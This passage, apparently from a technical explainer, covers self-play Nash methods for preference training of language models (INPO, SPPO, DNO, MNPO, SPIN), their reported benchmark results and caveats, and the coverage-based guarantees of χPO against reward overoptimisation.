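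Uniqueness can fail for written responses, although it looks safer than the other condition. If judges find two wordings of C equally good, any division of C's probability between them is an equilibrium. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) repeats the argument that games with several equilibria are vanishingly rare if win rates take arbitrary values, but win rates between written responses are less arbitrary. The regularised game always has a unique equilibrium, and the bounds on the average iterate need neither condition.

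### What the theorems leave out

In practice, a developer has to estimate win rates from comparisons. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it takes more than 100 comparisons to estimate one response's win rate to within 0.1. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, random errors with variance v raise the bound on EGPO's expected divergence from the regularised equilibrium by 4v · log(3n)/β, where n is the number of responses. With three responses and β = 0.1, keeping this term to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response in each half of each step.

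The updates also treat each response's probability as a number the developer can set separately, but a neural network's parameters affect many responses at once. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study self-play that adjusts parameters using sampled comparisons. They point out that such training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium without further assumptions about the network, because it may settle where small parameter changes no longer help. They therefore assume, roughly, that whenever the policy is far from its best reply, some small change in the parameters brings a clear improvement.

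Even then, their guarantee for plain self-play requires a large enough β, and training may be unstable if β is smaller. Also pulling the policy towards a recent version of itself removes this requirement. Their assumptions hold for a table of probabilities with suitable limits and for some more general policies, but this is still far from a proof for a large language model.

Finally, with a fixed set of comparisons, some learned preferences may stay wrong however long training runs. If a learned preference model is off by at most δ on every pair, an opponent can beat its equilibrium policy at most 1/2 + δ of the time. But a large error on a single pair can make that policy much easier to beat. Suppose the model in the running example has the right figures for A against B and for B against C, but predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. In the learned game A beats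 both other responses, so self-play converges to a policy that always answers A, even though people prefer C to A 70% of the time.

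## What happens when language models are trained by self-play?

The basic self-play update multiplies each response's probability by e^(s · win rate) and divides by Z_t, a sum over every possible response. A language model has too many possible responses to compute this sum, so developers instead sample responses from the current model, have a judge (usually another AI model) compare them, and train the network to fit the verdicts. One round of sampling, judging and training is called an iteration, and most experiments run three.

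### Turning the update into a loss

Taking logarithms of the update gives

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = s · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

Z_t is the same for every response to a prompt. Subtracting the equation for a second response y' therefore removes it, as in the derivation of DPO:

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π_{t+1}(y')/π_t(y')] = s · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

Let π be the policy in training, and write g(y) for log[π(y)/π_t(y)]. A developer could draw pairs of responses from π_t and minimise the average of

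( g(y) − g(y') − s · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] )².

This ideal loss is zero only when π is the updated policy. But it contains two win rates, and estimating each one takes many comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), prove that one comparison per pair is enough. If the judge picks y_w over y_l, the loss becomes

( g(y_w) − g(y_l) − s/2 )².

To see why this has the same minimum, expand both squares. Each contains the average of [g(y) − g(y')]², and terms without g don't affect where the minimum lies, so only the cross terms have to agree. In the sampled loss, the cross term is −s times the average of g(y_w) − g(y_l). Since y wins with probability P(y ≻ y'), that average for a given pair is ℓ(y, y') · [g(y) − g(y')], where ℓ is the preference margin. Both responses come from π_t, and swapping them reverses the sign of ℓ, so averaging over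 pairs gives

2E[g(y) · ℓ(y, π_t)] = 4E[g(y) · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)].

The sampled cross term is therefore −4s · E[g(y) · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]. In the ideal loss, the cross term is −2s times the average of [g(y) − g(y')] · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)]. For independent draws, this average is twice the covariance of g and the win rate. The mean win rate is 1/2, so the two cross terms are equal.

In the running example, with s = 2 and an even start, A wins 56.7% of the time and B wins 40%, so the ideal update sets g(A) − g(B) to 2 × 0.167 = 0.33. If the data contained only comparisons between A and B, the sampled loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.8, because A beats B 90% of the time. Adding the comparisons with C, which A usually loses and B usually wins, brings the gap down to the ideal 0.33.

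INPO also pulls the policy towards the reference policy. Including this pull changes g(y) to log π(y) − (1 − sβ) log π_t(y) − sβ log π_ref(y), and the same proof works.

The proof requires two independent draws from the current policy and a judge who picks each response as often as people would. In their experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues generate eight responses per prompt, run a knockout tournament, and train on the best against the worst. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that such pairs don't follow the distribution that the squared loss assumes. A judge who always picks the majority's favourite can also change the target, because the labels then show which response most people prefer but not by how much. Every margin in the running example becomes 1, and the equilibrium moves from 14%, 29% and 57% to a third each.

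### SPPO, DNO and MNPO

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, is a different method from Swamy and colleagues' SPO. It fits each response separately instead of subtracting one from another. Its loss is

( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − s · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2] )²,

with the win rate estimated from a few sampled opponents. The 1/2 comes from replacing log Z_t with s/2. This is accurate for small steps, since log Z_t lies between s/2 and s/2 + s²/8. But Wu and colleagues set s to 1,000. A response that wins 60% of the time then has a target of 100, which means multiplying its probability by e^100. The bound on how often an opponent can beat the average policy includes a term of s/8, here 125, so it guarantees nothing. With targets this large, the learning rate and the length of training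 probably determine how far the policy moves.

Wu and colleagues fit each response to its own target because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. DPO can widen that gap by making the loser much less likely, even if the winner's probability barely changes or also falls. SPPO gives the winner a positive target and the loser a negative one. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts these targets according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

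Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the same difference between two responses but uses a logistic loss. It defines

p = σ([g(y) − g(y')]/s) and q = σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)),

and minimises −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p). The minimum is at p = q, which again gives the ideal update. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so q can't exceed σ(1), or 73%.

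The practical version, DNO-Prct, makes a large approximation. As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an AI judge rates the responses, the developer keeps only pairs with a large gap in ratings, and training treats q as 1. The loss then becomes DPO's, with the current policy as the reference. This makes DNO-Prct a form of iterated DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh responses. It differs from other forms mainly in how it chooses pairs. Rosset and colleagues justify the approximation by rescaling the win rates so that a large difference brings q close to 1, but a two-point gap in ratings is not a measured difference in win rates.

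Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) compares the new policy with several earlier ones. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, give a general loss that measures the distance between a target and

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − Σ_j λ_j · log[π_{t−j}(y_w)/π_{t−j}(y_l)],

where the weights λ_j set how much each earlier policy counts. Different weights, distances and targets turn this into DPO, IPO, SPPO, INPO or DNO-Prct. Because the update behind MNPO averages pairwise win rates, the two-player equilibrium remains an equilibrium, and the extra opponents may steady the training without changing its target.

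| Method | What training adjusts | Compared with | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | Gap between winner and loser | Original or current policy | As large as possible |
| INPO | Gap between winner and loser | Mixture of original and current policy | s/2 |
| SPPO | Each response separately | Current policy | s · (win rate − 1/2) |
| DNO, in theory | Gap between two responses | Current policy | s · (difference in win rates) |
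| DNO-Prct | Gap between winner and loser | Current policy | As large as possible |
| MNPO | Gap between winner and loser | Mixture of several earlier policies | Fixed, or set by reward scores |

### SPIN imitates demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) has a similar name but a different goal. It needs no judge, only a set of demonstrations, which are good responses written by people or a stronger model. In each iteration, the model from the previous iteration writes a response to each prompt, and training treats the demonstration as the winner and the model's response as the loser. The loss is otherwise like DPO's, with the previous model as the reference.

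*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) analyses SPIN as a game between a policy and a reward function trained to distinguish the policy's responses from the demonstrations. The game ends when the two sets of responses are indistinguishable, so a perfect run reproduces the demonstrations. If the demonstrations in the running example always gave A, SPIN would converge to always giving A, which C beats 70% of the time. SPIN also treats the demonstration as the better response even when the model has written something better. Li and colleagues warn that such mislabelled pairs can destabilise training.

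### The first results

Many of the experiments use AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed opponent's answers. Judges tend to favour long answers, so developers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to adjust for differences in length.

Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on about 60,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback, with a third of the prompts in each of three iterations. The model generated five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. The model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and then 28.5%. The team's own run of iterated DPO peaked at 24.2% and ended at 22.3%, while iterated IPO ended at 20.1%. Another group's DPO model, which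 also used PairRM, reached 26.4%. SPPO raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%.

Mistral's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two iterations of SPPO, then slipped to 66.4. With iterated DPO, it fell to 64.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that fitting preferences may not always improve a model's general ability and can reduce it.

Tsai and colleagues report that the largest of the original DNO experiments, by Rosset and colleagues, used about ten times as many prompts over six iterations and brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also rated the training responses and supplied example answers.

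Zhang and colleagues tested INPO on a model based on Llama-3-8B, again for three iterations and with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. INPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 16.0% to 42.6%, while SPPO reached 32.8% and iterated DPO 28.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions, INPO reached 37.8%, SPPO 29.2% and iterated DPO 29.6%. Without the pull towards the reference policy, INPO scored about one point lower on both tests.

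### More opponents, and images

The MNPO experiments started from Gemma-2-9B-it, again ran for three iterations, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The reward model ArmoRM chose the winners and losers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO with earlier policies | 57.3% | 52.3% |

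MNPO leads INPO by only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, a raw win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so this lead could be due to chance. The 4.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is more substantial. Wu and colleagues also highlight AIME-24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where this version of MNPO scored 3.33%, or one correct answer, and the other methods in the table scored zero.

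A second version of MNPO gives each player a different reward model. It scored 56.0% to 59.6% on AlpacaEval and 50.3% to 51.2% on Arena-Hard, depending on the reward model. Because the players no longer optimize the same reward, the game isn't zero-sum and the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

The gap between INPO and SPPO depends heavily on the set-up. It was 9.8 points on AlpacaEval in the INPO experiments but 0.1 points in the MNPO experiments. When Tsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with SPPO, the resulting model scored slightly below the starting model. They had tuned only the learning rate, so they draw no conclusion about the method.

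Hu and colleagues apply the idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. The exact probability of an image is hard to compute, so their method, Diff.-NPO, uses the error in predicting the noise instead. It keeps DPO's logistic loss but compares the new model with a mixture of the original model and the previous one. Putting all the weight on the original model gives online DPO, and putting it all on the previous model gives what Hu and colleagues call pure self-play.

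For each prompt, the model generated eight images, five automatic scoring models ranked them, and training used the images with the best and worst average ranks. The same five models then graded the results. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diff.-NPO beat the original model's 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.8% for online DPO and 71.7% for SPIN. For the larger model SDXL, Diff.-NPO won 77.7% of the time and online DPO 74.2%. The SPIN model was already public, so its training was not matched to the others.

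An even mixture worked best overall. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average score from ImageReward, one of the graders, was 0.69 with all the weight on the original model, 0.89 with half, and 0.81 with a ninth. Replacing the logistic loss with INPO's squared loss substantially lowered the win rates. The graders also labelled the training pairs, so these results show that the method fits those graders better. People might judge the images differently.

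### Re-implementing DNO

Tsai and colleagues, at the software company Synopsys, rebuilt DNO-Prct from its published description and tested it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They ran the experiments in 2024 and published them in 2026. In each of three iterations, the model being trained (the student) wrote five responses to each of about 21,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4o (the teacher) added one response and rated all six from 0 to 6. A response rated at least 5 could be the winner in a training pair with any response rated at least two points lower. When a student response outscored the teacher's, a one-point lead was enough, because GPT-4o tends to overrate its own responses. Training also reused some pairs from earlier iterations, a practice Tsai and colleagues call data look-back.

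The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Iteration 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| Iteration 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

The larger models are Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Simpler methods have also produced small models that beat larger ones from the same family on this benchmark, so these wins are weaker evidence than they look. Against GPT-4-0613, an older opponent, the smaller Llama model's win rate rose from 49.6% to 70.2%, but offline DPO also reached 66.4%. Mistral's win rate peaked at 38.7% after the second iteration.

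Replacing GPT-4o as the rater with a larger open-weight model from the student's family preserved 62% of Llama's gain against GPT-4o and 82% of Mistral's. The rating step therefore doesn't need a proprietary model. But the team did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in these runs, so the whole procedure may still need one.

### Which parts of DNO matter?

Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure, using Llama and a separate training configuration. All figures are against GPT-4o.

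| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The run without look-back started from a different checkpoint, so it should be compared with a run from that checkpoint that used look-back. That run scored 44.9%, so look-back added about ten points. Tsai and colleagues suggest that without old pairs the model may return to habits that earlier training had penalised, but they did not check its responses for this.

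The version in which the teacher always wins resembles SPIN. It labels a student response as the loser even when GPT-4o rates it higher, which happened more often as the student improved. In the main Llama run, the first iteration produced about 25,000 pairs in which the teacher beat the student and 2,400 in which the student beat the teacher. By the third iteration, the student won more of these pairs than the teacher, 7,600 to 6,100, partly because the threshold for its wins was lower.

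The number of student responses per prompt had little effect. With one, three, five and seven responses, the win rates were 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2%. With one response, every training pair compares the student with the teacher, never with itself. That run still scored as well as the full procedure, with about a tenth as many pairs. Comparisons with the teacher may therefore account for more of the gain than self-play. But the runs differ in the number of training updates as well as the type of pair, so they don't establish this.

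The ablations also call for caution because four of the five versions have raw win rates within about a point of one another. Most of the apparent benefit therefore depends on the length adjustment, which nobody has validated for responses as long as the full procedure's. The team also ran each configuration only once. With nominally the same rating margin of two points, the full procedure scored 45.3% in the main run, 43.9% in the ablation configuration and 37.7% in a third pipeline that limited training steps. That spread is about as large as the effects of removing a component.

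### Can we trust the win rates?

In the main DNO experiments, GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses, rated the candidates, supplied the opponent's answers and judged the benchmark. A student can therefore score higher by sounding more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite research on this problem, called preference leakage, in which a measure of the judge's bias averaged about 24% when the judge had also generated the training data, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the generator were different models from the same family. These figures come from other settings, so we can't subtract them from the DNO gains. Changing the rater still leaves GPT-4o as the judge, so a judge from an unrelated family would be a better test.

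Models can also exploit the benchmark. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues, who built a "null model" that gives the same specially crafted reply to every instruction. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, nearly twice the Llama student's final score. A high score is evidence of what a particular judge prefers, which may not be quality, though this doesn't mean that the trained models exploit the benchmark.

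Response length is a more ordinary concern. Over three iterations, Llama's average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters and Mistral's from 1,375 to 7,506. GPT-4o's ratings had no explicit control for length, and length-controlled scores are only as reliable as the regression used to compute them. Comparing responses of equal length would show more clearly whether quality improved.

We also can't tell from these experiments, which used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, how developers train the models they sell. INPO came partly from Tencent AI Lab, but that shows only that at least one large developer has studied equilibrium training.

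### Does dropping Bradley–Terry help?

Self-play methods usually collect fresh responses from the current policy and use a new loss at once, and sometimes also replace the reward model with a general preference model. The fresh responses may explain much of the gain over offline training. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues suggesting that sampling from the current policy is the deciding factor. In their own experiments, DNO-Prct without teacher responses scored 37.0%, the same as offline DPO, but the two runs differed in data and amount of training. They also did not run offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first iteration, which would have shown whether later rounds of sampling add anything.

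The INPO experiments come closest to separating the other two changes. Zhang and colleagues ran INPO and iterated DPO with fresh responses, once with a Bradley–Terry reward model as the judge and once with a general preference model.

| Loss | Training judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterated DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
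| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Switching to INPO's loss while keeping the reward model adds 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. A reward model puts all responses in a single order, so this improvement can't come from handling cycles. INPO's finite target or its moving reference may make it a better training method. Replacing the reward model with a preference model adds between 0.2 and 5.4 points. This gain may not come from dropping the Bradley–Terry formula either, because the preference model was also more accurate on a standard test of judges. A cleaner experiment would compare two judges that are equally accurate on ordinary pairs but differ in whether they can represent cycles.

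Cycles also had little chance to affect training on most of the data. DNO-Prct orders each prompt's responses by rating, Diff.-NPO by average rank, and the main version of MNPO by reward score, and none of these orders can contain a cycle. INPO's preference model can produce cycles, but training keeps only one winner and one loser per prompt. SPPO comes closer to the theory because it averages PairRM's comparisons over five responses, and these comparisons can be intransitive. But Wu and colleagues did not test prompts with known cycles, and Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test intransitive preferences either.

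### How close do the models get to equilibrium?

A benchmark win rate measures a model's success against one opponent, while the duality gap depends on how it does against its strongest opponent. A model could beat GPT-4o's answers most of the time and still lose badly to another policy. The experiments above report benchmark scores and some comparisons between trained models, but no duality gaps. Tsai and colleagues also don't evaluate the equal mixture of all the policies in a run, although DNO's convergence guarantee applies to that mixture and not to the final model.

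Comparisons between trained models give partial information about whether self-play reached an equilibrium. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare their models with one another, later iterations beat earlier ones under DPO, IPO and SPPO. SPPO beat IPO in the first two iterations but lost to it in the third. PairRM had also supplied the training preferences, so this loss suggests that SPPO's final policy was not an equilibrium of the game it was meant to solve. Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success to its longer responses, which PairRM favours. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SPPO was well ahead of IPO, so getting closer to equilibrium under PairRM could have made SPPO's model do worse on that benchmark.

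A developer could estimate the gap by freezing the trained model and training a second one solely to beat it, using the same judge. If the second model won 60% of the time, the gap would be at least 0.2 on the probability scale. Failing to find a strong opponent would be weaker evidence that the gap is small, since a better training run might produce one.

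## Why is it enough to cover one good policy when responses have scores?

A fixed set of comparisons contains much more information about some responses than others, so a developer who cannot collect more has to train a policy without knowing how good the rare responses are. If every response has a score, the data only need to cover one good policy, meaning they contain enough of the responses it gives.

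### Measuring coverage

A coverage coefficient measures how much more often a policy gives some responses than the data do. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy generated the data and define the coefficient as

C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)], with y drawn from π.

The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible value. The table adapts one of their examples, with one prompt and four possible responses. The last column shows the coefficient of a policy that always gives the response in that row.

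| Response | Reference probability | True score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Useless | 49% | 0 | 2.04 |
| Clever | 0.5% | 1 | 200 |
| Flawed | 0.5% | 0 | 200 |

Some theorems use a worst-case coefficient, which is the largest ratio instead of the average. A policy that gives the plain response 90% of the time and the flawed one 10% has ratios of 1.8 and 20. Its coefficient is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.62, and its worst-case coefficient is 20.

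Single-policy coverage means that the coefficient is small for one target policy, while all-policy coverage means that it is small for every policy. Here the largest coefficient is 200. For language models, all-policy coverage can't be achieved, because a policy that always writes a text of reference probability e^(−50) has a coefficient of e^50. But some good policies have low coefficients no matter how many responses there are. For example, a policy that drops the worse half of what the reference policy writes and doubles the probability of the rest has a coefficient of 2.

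### Overoptimisation and pessimism

Suppose the developer has 100 comparisons, which contain 200 responses. The clever and flawed responses each appear once on average, and there is a 13% chance that neither appears. A neural network would still score both by extrapolating from the responses it has seen. To model this extrapolation, Huang and colleagues allow the reward model only two possible sets of scores: the true one, and one that swaps the scores of the clever and flawed responses. If neither response is in the data, both sets fit the data equally well, and the reward model may rank the flawed response first.

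A policy that maximises this learned score gives the flawed response every time. That response has a learned score of 1 but a true score of 0, while the reference policy averages 0.255. This is an example of overoptimisation. A method that relies on the learned score for every response needs all-policy coverage, because the reward model might overrate any of them.

Pessimism lowers each score according to how little evidence supports it. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a simple version in which the learner observes noisy scores instead of comparisons. For one prompt with k possible responses, the learner counts how often each response appears, N(y), averages its observed scores, and subtracts

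b(y) = √(4 log(2k/δ) / N(y)),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With four responses and δ = 5%, a response that appears 100 times loses 0.45. A response that never appears starts from 0 and loses 1. If the observed averages are accurate, the plain response ends up with 0.05, the useless one with about −0.46, and the two unseen ones with −1. The learner now prefers the plain response. It misses the clever one, but no method could reliably find that response in data that do not contain it.

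Why does only the target policy need coverage? Let J(π) be a policy's average true score and Ĵ(π) its average lowered score. Suppose that no lowered score exceeds the true one, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest Ĵ. Then for any target π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

The first step holds because π̂ is at least as good as its lowered score, and the second because no policy has a higher lowered score than π̂. What remains is the amount by which pessimism marks down the target itself, which is at most the average of 2b(y) over the target's responses. The penalties on all other responses have dropped out. Marking down the flawed response by 1 or by 1,000 doesn't affect the comparison with the plain one, because each response has a value of its own. (In the preference game this argument fails, because a policy's value depends on its opponent.)

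With n observations, N(y) is about n · π_ref(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the target's average penalty is at most about √(4 log(2k/δ) · k · C(π*) / n). A target with four times the coefficient therefore needs four times as much data for the same guarantee. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for offline learning. If the target's worst-case coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that generated the data.

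### How χPO changes DPO

Counting doesn't work for language models, since most long texts appear in a dataset once or never. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO (chi-PO), first published in 2024, builds pessimism into DPO's loss instead. Let z(y) = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). DPO's loss compares β log z for the winner and the loser, and χPO replaces log z with z + log z:

−log σ( β[z(y_w) + log z(y_w)] − β[z(y_l) + log z(y_l)] ).

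The full method also caps the difference inside σ, in either direction, at twice the range of the true scores.

The extra z comes from a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Huang and colleagues define this as

D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E[(z(y) − 1)²], with y drawn from π_ref.

Many textbooks omit the ½. When it is included, C(π) = 1 + 2D(π ‖ π_ref), so penalizing this divergence also penalizes the coverage coefficient.

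DPO works because the scores can be recovered from the best policy under a KL penalty. The same approach extends to other penalties that average a function f(z) over the reference policy's responses. Each score then equals β times the derivative of f, plus a constant. For the KL divergence, f is z log z and its derivative is log z + 1. For the χ² divergence, f is ½(z − 1)² and its derivative is z − 1. The two derivatives add up to z + log z. χPO needs both penalties because the best policy under a χ² penalty alone may give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the score fails for those responses. The KL penalty prevents this, and even a very small weight on it is enough for the guarantee.

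The new term limits how far training can raise the probability of a response. If the scores span a range R, χPO's ideal policy multiplies no response's probability by more than 1 + R/β. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the example with four responses, suppose that the reward model has wrongly ranked the flawed response first. With β = 0.1, the two penalties give these policies:

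| Policy | Plain | Flawed | Clever or useless | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.255 |
| KL penalty (DPO) | 40% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.201 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.467 |

DPO lowers the probability of the plain response, even though that response usually beats the useless one. Huang and colleagues connect this to the drop in winning responses' probabilities that other researchers have observed when using DPO.

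### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem assumes that preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, that the reference policy generated the data, and that the developer's model can represent the ideal policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes a limit on the range of the scores that the model's probabilities imply. With n comparisons, χPO's shortfall J(π*) − J(π̂) is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

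√(C(π*) · log|Π| / n) + β · C(π*) + log|Π| / (βn),

where |Π| is the number of policies that the model can represent. The bound holds for every target π* at once, so the developer doesn't have to know which policies the data cover. The reference policy is one possible target, with a coefficient of 1, so with enough data and a suitable β the trained policy can't be much worse than the model it started from. If the data cover no good policy, however, the theorem promises little improvement.

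The proof has three steps. First, let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the learned score differences between pairs of responses from the reference policy. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Next, the proof transfers this error to other policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on policy π's responses is

Σ π_ref(y) · z(y) · |error(y)| ≤ √(Σ π_ref(y) · z(y)²) · √(Σ π_ref(y) · error(y)²) = √C(π) · ε.

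The coverage coefficient therefore measures how much the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate when the policy changes.

Finally, π̂ is the best policy for its own implied scores minus the penalty. Comparing it with π* under that objective, and leaving out the KL part and some constants, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε√C(π*) + βC(π*)/2 + [ε√C(π̂) − βC(π̂)/2].

The danger of overoptimisation lies in the bracket, because training may have moved π̂ to responses the data hardly cover, where ε√C(π̂) is huge. But the penalty grows in proportion to C(π̂), while the possible error grows only with its square root, so the bracket can't exceed ε²/(2β) whatever policy training produces. Without the penalty, the bound would depend on the coverage of π̂, and a guarantee made in advance would have to allow for every policy.

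To deal with the KL part, Huang and colleagues assume in their proof that the KL divergence is at most the χ² divergence. This is not always true, because they define the χ² divergence with a factor of ½. For the policy that always gives the plain response, the KL divergence is 0.69 and the χ² divergence is 0.5. Elsewhere they state the correct bound, which is twice the χ² divergence, and using it changes only the constants.

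The parameter β balances two errors. Too large a β keeps the policy too close to the reference, and the term βC(π*)/2 dominates, while too small a β lets the policy exploit errors in the scores, and ε²/(2β) dominates. With ε = 0.1 and C(π*) = 2, the bound on the shortfall is smallest at β = 0.07, where it equals 0.28. A β ten times larger or smaller raises the bound to 0.86.

The best β is ε/√C(π*), but the developer usually doesn't know C(π*). If they set β without it, the amount of data they need grows with the square of C(π*). Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from the data.

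The constants are also very large. They include e^(2R), because judges who nearly always agree reveal little about how far apart two scores are. Suppose the true scores span a range of 1, the implied scores span a range of 2, the target has a coefficient of 2, and log|Π| is only about 10. The proof still requires more than a billion comparisons to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. The theorem shows how the amount of data needed depends on coverage, but a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.

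### Why a KL penalty is too weak

If the only penalty is on the KL divergence, the bracket in the proof becomes ε√C(π̂) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref). Suppose the policy always gives one response, whose reference probability is one in a million. Its error could be as large as 1,000ε, but its KL divergence is only 13.8, so β would have to be at least 72ε to cancel the error. Its χ² divergence is about 500,000, so with a χ² penalty, a β of 0.002ε is enough.

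In the example with four responses, raising β to 0.22 brings the plain response up to 83%, but a KL penalty this strong also stops the policy from acting on small differences in score. Huang and colleagues use this to construct a harder problem for each n, adding a second prompt on which the best response leads by only log 2/(2 log n), or 0.075 for n = 100. They prove that whatever β the developer chooses, there is at least a 6% chance that the data cannot separate the two sets of scores. If training then settles on the wrong set, the shortfall is at least a constant times 1/log n.

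χPO's shortfall on the same problems is at most of order 1/√n. Halving an error of order 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, so a developer with 10,000 would need 40,000. Halving an error of order 1/log n takes the square of the number, or 100 million. The same construction defeats DPO+SFT, which adds a term for imitating known responses to DPO's loss. That method's single-policy guarantee requires a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy.

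A method with a KL penalty can still have good guarantees if it also includes a separate source of pessimism. Ji and colleagues combine a KL penalty with the count-based one, and measure success by the penalised objective instead of the plain score. For S prompts with k responses each, the error is of order SkC(π*)/(βn) when β is large and √(SkC(π*)/n) when it is small, where C(π*) is the worst-case coefficient. They prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. By contrast, the bound they cite for a method without pessimism contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that pessimism also gives an error of order 1/n when the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained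 one.

### χPO on a summarisation task

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1b, a model with 1 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives the average win rate over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
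| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With a weak penalty, DPO collapses and χPO stays near 51%, but a developer would not choose that setting for DPO. In the standard set-up, with β = 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods differ by less than the standard error. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to long training and a small β, but it doesn't show that the best χPO model is better than the best DPO model. The same β also keeps χPO closer to the reference policy than DPO, so equal values of β don't regularize the two methods equally.

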